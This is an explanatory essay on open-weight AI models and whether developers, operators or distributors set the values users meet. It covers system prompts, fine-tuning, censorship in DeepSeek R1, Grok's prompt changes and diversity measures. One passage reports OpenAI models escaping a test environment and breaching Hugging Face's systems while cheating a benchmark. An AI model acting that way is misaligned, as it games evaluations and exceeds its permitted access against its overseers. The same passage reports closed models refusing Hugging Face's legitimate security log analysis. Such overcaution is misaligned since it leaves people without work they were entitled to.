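# Open-weight AI models and the distributors who decide which values reach users

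## What would it mean for open models to keep AI values diverse?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, alter and run on their own hardware. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, held more than 3 million models in September 2026, according to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). With so many available, a government, church or newspaper that dislikes the answers of one company's model can run another and adjust it, and many people infer from this that AI will keep a wide range of values. But most people use AI through an assistant, app or phone that somebody else controls, and whoever controls it may choose the model and its instructions. Whether open models keep AI's values diverse depends on whether the freedom to choose and adjust a model matters more than distributors' control over the AI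 most people use.

### Weights and values

A language model is a very large formula. Its weights are the numbers in that formula, often many billions of them, and training adjusts them until the formula turns a request into a useful reply. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, defines a model as open if its weights are available online. Anyone with the skill and hardware can then download the weights and fine-tune them, which means training them further on their own data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its servers. Users send their requests over the internet, and the developer decides who gets access and what changes to allow.

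Open-weight is a weaker property than open-source. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. People can therefore change how such a model behaves without being able to trace what caused its original behavior.

Open weights also don't determine where a model runs. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation described a dissident who plans a protest with an AI's help. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, a company holds her questions and a government can ask for them, whereas if she downloads a model, they stay on her laptop. But Gladstein conceded that the models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. Someone who wants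 a large open model but lacks the hardware still has to use someone else's server, and its operator can add its own instructions.

A model's values are the regular patterns in what it refuses, what it recommends, what it presents as true or contested, and what it prioritizes when aims conflict. This definition applies whether or not a model believes anything. Testers can observe these patterns by giving two systems the same request and comparing the replies.

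One such comparison arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat a benchmark. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyze the attack logs, but they refused on security grounds. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that open models Hugging Face ran itself completed the analysis.

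A second case concerns what a model treats as true and worth bringing up. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). A month earlier, Grok would presumably have answered the same baseball question without mentioning South Africa.

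Velez and colleagues deliberately produced a third case. They ran a chatbot on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and made it favorable toward social media for some users and balanced for others. The values differed even though the weights were the same, because the researchers had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before the user writes anything. Researchers can also look for such differences systematically. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models (2025)* starts from a list of over 3,000 values, pairs them at random and has language models write requests that force a trade-off between the values in each pair.

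### Two rival claims

The best-known advocate of the first claim is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript of the keynote he gave at the United Nations in June 2026. LeCun predicted that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and said that "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system". He argued that if a handful of companies in the United States and China supply all the assistants, their biases will become everyone's, harming languages, political opinion and democracy. Most countries cannot afford to train a competitive model alone, but they could share the cost of one open model and then each fine-tune it for their own population. LeCun compared the resulting range of assistants to a diverse press. Maddyness reported that he told an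 audience in Paris the same month that anyone could fit an assistant to their own "value system, political views, and interests". LeCun has a stake in this proposal because he helped to launch the shared model, Project Tapestry.

A testable version of the claim is that as alterable models get cheaper and better, more separate groups set the values of the AI that people actually use, and the values people encounter differ more widely. If the number of available models grew for years while users kept encountering the same few outlooks, that would cast doubt on the claim.

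The second claim is that whoever controls users' access to AI sets the values they encounter, whatever models exist. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the most careful case for it in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect today's narrow AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) to merge into a single digital concierge for each person. Someone who reads the news on several social networks still sees some variety, because no one network controls everything they see. An agent that browsed for them would control both what they see and how it is presented. It would also have learned their habits over years, and a new agent would have to start without that history. They think companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft will own most of these agents by default, since they already have the users and the data and can buy or undercut newcomers.

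By November 2026, part of this had happened. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) noted that all the major AI companies had released personal agents since the middle of the year, and counted 29 products in the family that Google's assistant draws on and 18 in Microsoft's. Colville was presenting a report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so this emphasis is to be expected.

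If distributors decide which values reach users, then changing who controls distribution should change the values users encounter, even if the available models stay the same. Adding new models without changing who controls distribution should have little effect. It would count against this claim if a good open model drew large numbers of ordinary users away to assistants with different values, or if distributors let users set the values themselves.

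Both camps want capable models that no platform owns, but they disagree about whether such models are enough. Kapoor and colleagues list them as one remedy, alongside common technical standards and market regulation. LeCun argues that open models are enough, largely on the basis of history. In the late 1990s a new website needed proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems, and within a few years commodity hardware and open-source software had wiped out that business. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the US telecommunications agency NTIA's 2024 report on open models, draws a less optimistic lesson from the same period, noting that the few companies that now dominate technology rose to prominence while the industry was embracing open source. Both accounts are accurate, because open-source software took over servers while a small number of companies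 built on top of it and kept the users.

### The open-weights letter and its signatories

The first claim got its largest show of support in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models, and some US officials were considering restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the industry's response, an open letter dated July 24. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. By August 2 the letter had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

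The signatories argued that open weights let organizations build on advanced models without training their own, create competition at every layer of the industry, and free customers from dependence on one provider. The customers they had in mind were startups, universities, hospitals and factories. They admitted that nobody can recall weights after release, but held that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside scrutiny makes models safer. They made no argument about the moral or political values of models, or about defaults, app stores or phones. Their letter supports the first claim only indirectly, by defending the supply of models that the claim depends on.

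Most of the prominent signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when more organizations run models, as Axios pointed out, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a fellow signatory, for $12.93 billion. Google and OpenAI signed although they mainly sell closed models. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all promote their own assistants through products people already use. Neither Apple nor Anthropic is on it. A company that owns the route to the user may welcome cheap and plentiful models, because they lower the price of something it needs without threatening its position. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could thus say that the biggest risk in AI is a single entity having too much control, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported, while running one of the largest distributors in the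 world.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He denied ever seeking a ban and agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed about safety, doubting that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while a defense takes years. He asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also has an interest here, since it sells closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that extra scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture.

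Other critics distrusted the whole argument. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) thought self-interest had taken over every side of the debate, including academics, whose research depends on open models. Artzi still saw a serious case for openness because a plurality of models might guard against "a single mode of thinking". Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, disclosed the job and left Google out of the discussion. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) objected that the industry's rival letters only seem to contradict each other and lead to the same future. Of these objections, Scott's comes closest to the second claim. Even if Amodei's objection were entirely right, it wouldn't settle who sets the values for most users.

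### What people could use and what they meet

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing diversity of supply, which is the variety among the models people could use, with diversity of exposure, which is the variety among the models they actually use, weighted by how much they use each one.

Open models seem to be in good supply, but their number overstates the variety of values among them. *Economies of Open Intelligence (2025)* covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, and in September 2026 Mozilla estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many models, however, are repackaged versions of a few originals, and according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI (2026)*, the originals' creators hold most of the power to build in values. NTIA warned in 2024 that open weights could make a market look more competitive than it is, while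 a few companies still control the computing power and the skilled staff. Hobbyists who run models at home face similar bottlenecks. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center (2026)*, a shrinking group of intermediaries controls which models those users can easily find and which load by default.

A chatbot's slant can only persuade people who encounter it, and Velez and colleagues measured how much this matters. They had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks, then split them at random for another eight. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic. Eight weeks of hidden slant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations,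 with a confidence interval that extends down to zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, compared with 1 point for the hidden slant. Four in ten people in the hidden-slant group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. Those who did encounter it moved only about 0.07, probably because a passing remark persuades much less than a whole conversation. They also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less keen to keep using it. These results count against the idea that a distributor could quietly steer a nation's politics, but the experiment tested opinion on only one policy, and a model's values can also affect people without persuading them, as when the closed models turned Hugging Face away.

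### Putting a number on diversity

To compare supply with exposure, it helps to have the same measure for both. Call whoever makes the last effective decision about a model's values for a given user the value-setter, and let s₁, s₂ and so on stand for the value-setters' shares of use. The effective number of value-setters is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N is the number of equal-sized value-setters that would give the same concentration. The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight, so even a large number of tiny providers adds little to the sum.

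In an invented country, developers download twenty open models, each from a different owner, in equal numbers. Each model has a share of 0.05, the squares add up to 0.05, and N is 20. But the country's residents reach AI through four assistants, with 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent of use. The squares of those shares are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.345, so N is 2.9. If another twenty models appeared with equal downloads, N for downloads would double, but N for assistants would stay at 2.9 until people switched assistants or someone else took control of an assistant's values. Real shares are much harder to determine.

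N has an obvious flaw for this purpose: it counts owners and ignores what their products do. Four companies might run assistants that answer every contested question alike. The remedy is to add a distance d between each pair, from 0 for two assistants that always answer alike to 1 for two that never do. A tester could estimate d as the fraction of a fixed set of contested requests on which the two replies differ in substance. Diversity is then

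D = the sum, over all pairs, of share × share × distance

D is the average distance between the assistants of two users picked at random, with each pair counted in both orders. Ecologists call it Rao's quadratic entropy and use it to compare habitats whose species may be closely or distantly related. The expression 1 / (1 − D) converts D back into an effective number, which equals N when every distance is 1. All the cases below are invented.

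| Case | N | D | N adjusted for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty equal models, all distances 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Four assistants (50, 25, 15, 10 percent), all distances 1 | 2.9 | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| The same four assistants, all distances 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Twenty equal models, all distances 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Two equal assistants, distance 0.8 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.67 |

Twenty owners of near-identical models provide barely more diversity than one owner would, and much less than two assistants that really disagree. The third row could describe four companies that all built on the same popular open model and changed it only lightly. NTIA noted that a widely adopted open model could create a monoculture of its own.

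D depends heavily on which requests are in the test. Two assistants that agree about arithmetic but differ about abortion will look similar or different depending on the mix of questions, so a value of D means little without the list of requests used to measure it.

D also averages over all users. A model used by one person in a thousand adds only about 0.002 to D, even if it differs from all the others on every question. Yet that model may be the only one worth having for the dissident in Gladstein's essay. A low score for exposure would therefore refute the claim that open models keep AI's values diverse for most people, but not the more modest claim that people with enough skill and determination can find an alternative.

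## Who sets an AI's values once its weights are public?

Someone who downloads a model takes over some of the decisions that shape its behavior. The developer has already made the earliest ones, and whoever runs the model makes the last. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) lists four places where a company can restrict output: the choice of training data, the training, the prompt, and guardrails around the model. Assistants that search the web, remember their users and carry out tasks have several more. The table follows the order in which they take effect. The operator is whoever runs the product, which may be the developer, another company or the user.

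| Point of control | Who controls it | What it can and cannot change | Cost of a change | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Developer | Knowledge, skills and default framing, but not each answer | Very high after training | Rarely |
| Training on preferred answers | Developer | Refusals, tone and stance, but little knowledge | High | Only through the replies |
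| Later fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights | The same, plus some knowledge; much inherited behavior stays | Hours to weeks of computing | Only if the publisher discloses it |
| System prompt | Operator | Stance, topics and tone, but not skills | Minutes of writing | Only if the operator publishes it |
| Filters on input and output | Operator | Can block or replace a reply, but not improve it | Low | The block, but not the rule behind it |
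| Search sources | Operator | The facts and opinions behind a reply, but not how the model weighs them | Low to moderate | Partly, if the product cites them |
| Memory | Operator, sometimes the user | How replies fit the person, but not the model's general outlook | Low, but moving it elsewhere is harder | Partly |
| Routing between models | Operator | Which model answers, but not how that model was trained | Low | Rarely |
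| Permission to act | Operator, phone maker and outside services | What the assistant can do, but not what it says | Low, but other firms may have to agree | Mostly |

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Anyone can also become an operator and control everything from the system prompt down, but only for people who use that operator's version. The effects of the developer's training before release stay in the weights until somebody trains over them.

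### What the developer fixes before release

Training data can slant a model without anyone intending it. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, gave Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American open-weight model, the same Chinese sentences in mainland China's simplified characters and Taiwan's traditional characters. The probability that the model answered yes to the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China was 91 percent in simplified characters and 6 percent in traditional ones. Matching statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such gap. Ko also found that, in a set of 740,000 Chinese web documents, simplified texts about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as traditional texts did. Ordinary web text is therefore a likely cause, but Nvidia also trained Bolt on data generated with Chinese models, which may have contributed. Nvidia's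 bias tests covered only English.

Fortune (2026) described a related study in *Nature* that examined Chinese media text in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use for training. Fortune noted that the study's evidence did not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, by choosing what data to train it on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data and to security exercises in a later stage, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on all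 the data. On a test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, the full version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent and DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash 85.7 percent. Removing the security data and exercises undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

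Moonshot explained that it didn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. A closed developer can leave such a skill in the model and put filters in front of it. TechInformed reported that when government testers compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they used the closed models without the safeguards that the public versions have. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can run it without Moonshot's filters, so training was the company's last chance to make a decision that would reach every user. A system prompt can't supply a skill the model never learned, and a user who missed the announcement would have no way of knowing what Moonshot had left out. Somebody with suitable data and enough computing power could still try to train the model in that skill, and the released version is already very capable at hacking.

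Developers also train a model on answers they prefer, which sets most of what it refuses and much of how it frames an issue. Users notice refusals more easily than framing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked three generations of one model family about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The refusal rate fell from 25 percent to zero, while the slant toward the party's account rose to the top of the scale. Counting only refusals would have suggested that the developer was loosening its control. The slant scores are rough because another AI assigned them, and AI judges often disagreed with a human rater on fine distinctions.

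Testing a model in only one language can also miss a slant. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US standards agency NIST, found that this older Moonshot model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

Giving a model a new slant takes very little fine-tuning. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 answers about Taiwan in the style of the Chinese government. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its math and science scores hardly changed. The censorship also spread to sensitive topics that the added answers didn't cover.

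Removing a slant is harder, partly because people remove refusals instead. Volunteers publish versions of open models altered to stop refusing requests, and some users expect these to be free of political bias as well. Ko compared two such versions with their originals on a scale from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's. In Nvidia's Bolt, the alteration moved the score by at most 0.06. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it ended every refusal about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and moved the score by 0.21 to 0.34. But the altered model's answers, in both Chinese scripts and in English, still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

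Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so hardly neutral, but the comparison between versions doesn't depend on which side is right. The larger limitation is that Ko tested only two pairs of models, all heavily compressed to fit on a home computer.

A four-sentence system prompt moved the same altered Qwen to between 0.93 and 0.97. In this case, the prompt had a far larger effect than changing the weights, but anyone who wants that effect has to include the prompt every time.

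### What the operator adds

Musk's company xAI repeatedly and publicly used Grok's system prompt this way. In February 2025, a change to the prompt briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. The "white genocide" episode in May also began with one staff member's addition to the prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

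The July changes were company policy. PolitiFact recounts that xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then praised Hitler, and xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction. On July 11 it told Grok to be more independent and to distrust the mainstream media, and on July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

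*New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under its successive prompts. By July 11, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). xAI could shift Grok's politics within days at almost no cost, but it couldn't control the shift precisely. Prompts may not explain everything the public saw, because xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9.

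xAI meanwhile sold businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A business customer and a user of Musk's social network X could therefore get different politics from the same company's AI. Outsiders could work this out because xAI published its prompts. With an unpublished prompt, they would have had only the answers to go on.

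An operator can also shape answers through search. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions on X before replying. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI changed the prompt to stop this. An operator can similarly influence answers by choosing which newspapers or websites an assistant may search, even if the weights and the prompt are balanced.

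An assistant's advice can change if its memory records that the user is devout or in debt. The technology publisher O'Reilly distinguishes between memory stored in a company's account and memory stored in files that move with the user from one agent to another. Users can often read the stored notes but seldom know which ones affected a given reply.

With routing, the operator chooses which model answers each request. A product can send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or change suppliers overnight. Apple uses Google's Gemini in Siri, for example, so users can't tell from the assistant's name whose training produced the answer. An operator that starts with an open model can also swap it for a closed one without asking its users.

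Permission to act matters most for agents. If an assistant can order a taxi from only one company, it favors that company regardless of its weights. This control is more visible to users than the others, because they notice what the assistant can't do and often have to approve payments. But an operator can't grant every permission alone, since the phone's operating system and the taxi company may also have to allow the action.

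### DeepSeek R1 by four routes

R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, shows how these controls combine. DeepSeek has all of them in its own app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that check both the question and the reply, and interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. DeepSeek sets the values here, within limits imposed by the Chinese state. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", and providers must register a service before launch. By November 2025, providers had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

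A second route is to rent the model and send it questions from one's own software. Renting from DeepSeek doesn't avoid the filters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some politically sensitive questions sent to R1 this way returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Another hosting company can run the same weights without that filter, but the training still affects the model's answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) distinguishes in general terms between a filter, which applies only to the provider's own service, and a restriction in the weights, which is in every copy.

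Naseh and colleagues measured how much of R1's censorship is in the weights. They asked the model 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and it censored every answer on 66 of those topics. Nearly all the censored answers in their collection of about 10,000 prompts were stock statements favorable to China, and fewer than 3 percent were open refusals. The topics came from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, so these figures describe R1 at its most restricted and are a poor guide to its everyday answers.

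A customer who rents R1 from an independent host and changes nothing still gets much of DeepSeek's political training. The customer can set the model's values instead by writing an effective system prompt or fine-tuning the model. The host chooses which version to run and whether to add its own filters, so it can have the final say.

Perplexity, an AI search company, went further and retrained the model. The company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and published the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues gave this version the roughly 10,000 prompts that R1 had censored, and it censored none of them. But it wasn't especially accurate. When two AI judges compared its answers with those the researchers had drawn out of the original R1, they preferred R1-1776's on factual grounds only 42 and 38 percent of the time. In one answer,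 R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

The owner of an app built on R1-1776 makes the final decision about which values reach its users, and can add a prompt, filter the replies or replace the model. If the owner changes nothing, users get the values Perplexity chose, starting with its judgment of which 300 topics needed correction. Users of the app have no more access to the weights than they would in DeepSeek's app.

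Someone who runs the model on their own computer controls everything except the training already done. The full R1 is too large for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released small models, made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's output, a technique called distillation. Fortune (2025) tried one on a MacBook, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It would not discuss whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, though it readily answered the same question about Trump. Naseh and colleagues found that the six small models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the prompts that R1 had censored.

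Someone who runs a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 on her laptop gets some of R1's ability with very little of its censorship, even if she has changed nothing. She sets her assistant's values if she picks the model for its outlook or adjusts it. Otherwise they come from Meta or Alibaba, which trained the base model, and from DeepSeek, which chose the examples for the distillation.

Running the best open models at home has become harder since then. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* calls it impractical to run locally. Moonshot also gave it a more restrictive license than its predecessor, K2. Most people who want to use it will have to rent it or go through an app.

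### Who uses the freedom to change a model

In Softcoded's *Open House*, a designer of model behavior at Arcee AI, an American startup that releases open weights, writes that the overwhelming majority of users take a model exactly as it shipped. The designer used to work on closed models at Microsoft, where decisions about a model's behavior were "in some small way, law". At Arcee they are suggestions, because someone with "a weekend and a GPU" can train them away. But the hospitals, law firms and startups that adapt a model all start from those suggestions, and the designer doubts that fine-tuning can fix a badly made original.

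Professional developers change more, but they seldom change the weights. The engineer Addy Osmani told O'Reilly that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights", though they constantly rewrite the instructions, tools and files around the model. These are two practitioners' impressions, and both may underestimate the hobbyists who publish altered models on Hugging Face. Still, the impressions fit the technical evidence. Few people have a reason to retrain a model if a few sentences can move it from one end of a political scale to the other.

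A system prompt can steer a closed model too, as it did with Claude in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, which weakens the case for open weights as the source of diverse values. But open weights also let people retrain a model deeply, run it without the developer's filters, and keep using it after the developer has changed or withdrawn it. Hugging Face relied on this independence from the developer after its breach, and a newspaper might do the same if a supplier's rules kept its assistant from discussing a war.

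Influence over a model's values could shift back from prompts to weights. The software developer Drew Breunig argued to O'Reilly that each new version of the leading models moves more of a product's behavior out of text that customers can edit and into the weights. Breunig has begun using the open models GLM and Kimi because they follow directions better inside custom software. If Breunig is right, prompts will affect behavior less than they did with Grok and Qwen, and access to the weights will matter more. That access would still help operators first, because people who use an open model through someone else's app can't retrain it, just as users of X couldn't edit Grok's prompt.

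## How different are the values of the available models?

The more the available models differ in their values, the more variety a distributor could remove by choosing among them. Researchers have reached very different conclusions about how much the models differ, largely because they measure different things.

### How researchers measure a model's values

The oldest method is the questionnaire. Researchers give a model a political test written for people, such as the Political Compass, or a survey of moral values, and score its choices. This is easy to do, but few users ask an assistant to tick "agree" or "strongly disagree", and Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) point out in *IssueBench* that models often take different positions when they write freely. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas.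 On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people.

Models also adjust to whoever seems to be asking. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which covers six leading models, political tests partly measure a model's tendency to give answers that would please the kind of person who would run such a test. The paper recommends varying the asker's identity and reporting how much the score changes. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* that Brazilian researchers tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted their political language toward the user's leaning.

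A less direct method is to have models describe public figures. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden. They then showed the model each of its descriptions in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. This let them profile each model without asking for its opinions. The result depends on the list of names, however, and theirs has too many Westerners, especially Americans, and too few Africans.

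Open-ended prompts come closest to ordinary use. Röttger and colleagues took 3,916 templates from real requests, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative wordings to make 2.49 million prompts. That is too many replies for people to read, so another AI has to judge which side each one takes. Their judge almost never confused support with opposition, but was less reliable at telling a one-sided text from a mostly one-sided one. The prompts are also limited to English.

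Refusals are the easiest difference to count, but a model can stop refusing and give more slanted answers, as Frank's tests of one Chinese model family showed. Refusals may also come from a filter rather than the model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Claude 4 Opus flatly refused far more requests about biology than about other subjects because Anthropic had added a separate safety classifier. The refused requests included one for a study plan in synthetic biology.

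### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models are alike concerns their writing more than their values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) started with 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 open and closed models and collected 50 replies per request from each. To compare the replies, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

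When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its replies was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired replies to different requests. Replies from China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, and both models used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to advertise an iPhone case. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 replies to a request for a metaphor about time. The replies formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

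In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the study's main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and added eleven other topics. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, as the original study had done, kept only 25 to 41 percent of the variation. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all found more than two clusters.

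Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of replies and a weaver in 13.6 percent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. (Some replies offered several metaphors.) In the replies that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the open-weight models they studied, the river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics. The replies had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, so the two-cluster description was wrong, but they were hardly more diverse than it suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this, but think the rare metaphors matter because a better prompt could bring them out.

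Their criticism of the similarity scores is more serious. Two replies to the same request share a topic, much of their vocabulary and usually a format, while replies to unrelated requests share none of these. Any group of competent writers would look uniform by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared replies that used different ideas to answer the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas both with an AI labeler and by clustering the embeddings.

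| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05 percent |
| Same request, different ideas according to an AI labeler | 0.70 | 20 percent |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32 percent |
| Same request, all pairs in the original study | not given | 61 percent |

Even under this stricter comparison, the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. So some convergence is real, though much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested. The 61 percent figure comes from repeated replies by the same model, so it mainly shows that models repeat themselves. Average similarity between different models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is barely above the level for replies with different ideas. But if all models share a writing style, even replies with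 different ideas would score as more similar, which would hide some of the convergence.

Jiang and colleagues had also concluded that more variety would require changes in training, because a sampling method meant to increase it had done little. Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the request in five ways, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Each rewording beat the original on about 80 to 92 percent of their diversity measurements. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable replies fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the labeler could classify fewer of the replies, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

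It is still well established that models repeat themselves, and newer models do so about as much as older ones. Different models also favor the same answers to at least some requests, as when they compare time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, though, and nobody has established that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies for comparison, but suspected that most of the people they paid had used AI.

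None of this measures values directly. Two assistants could both call time a river but disagree about whether Taiwan belongs to China, or they could sound quite different but refuse the same requests. Essays for and against the death penalty would probably have fairly similar embeddings, because they cover the same subject in much the same vocabulary. To compare values, researchers have to record which side a model takes.

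### Where models agree and where they differ

In November 2024, Röttger and colleagues compared the stances of eight models on a range of issues and found very little difference. Seven were open models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, and one was a closed model, GPT-4o-mini. Each had a clear default stance on at least 70 percent of the issues, and the stances were nearly the same across models. On a scale of divergence from 0 to 1, no pair of models averaged more than 0.02. A score that low still allows for some difference. For example, two models that wrote in favor of something 50 and 67 percent of the time, and against it otherwise, would also score about 0.02, though they would usually leave a reader with the same impression.

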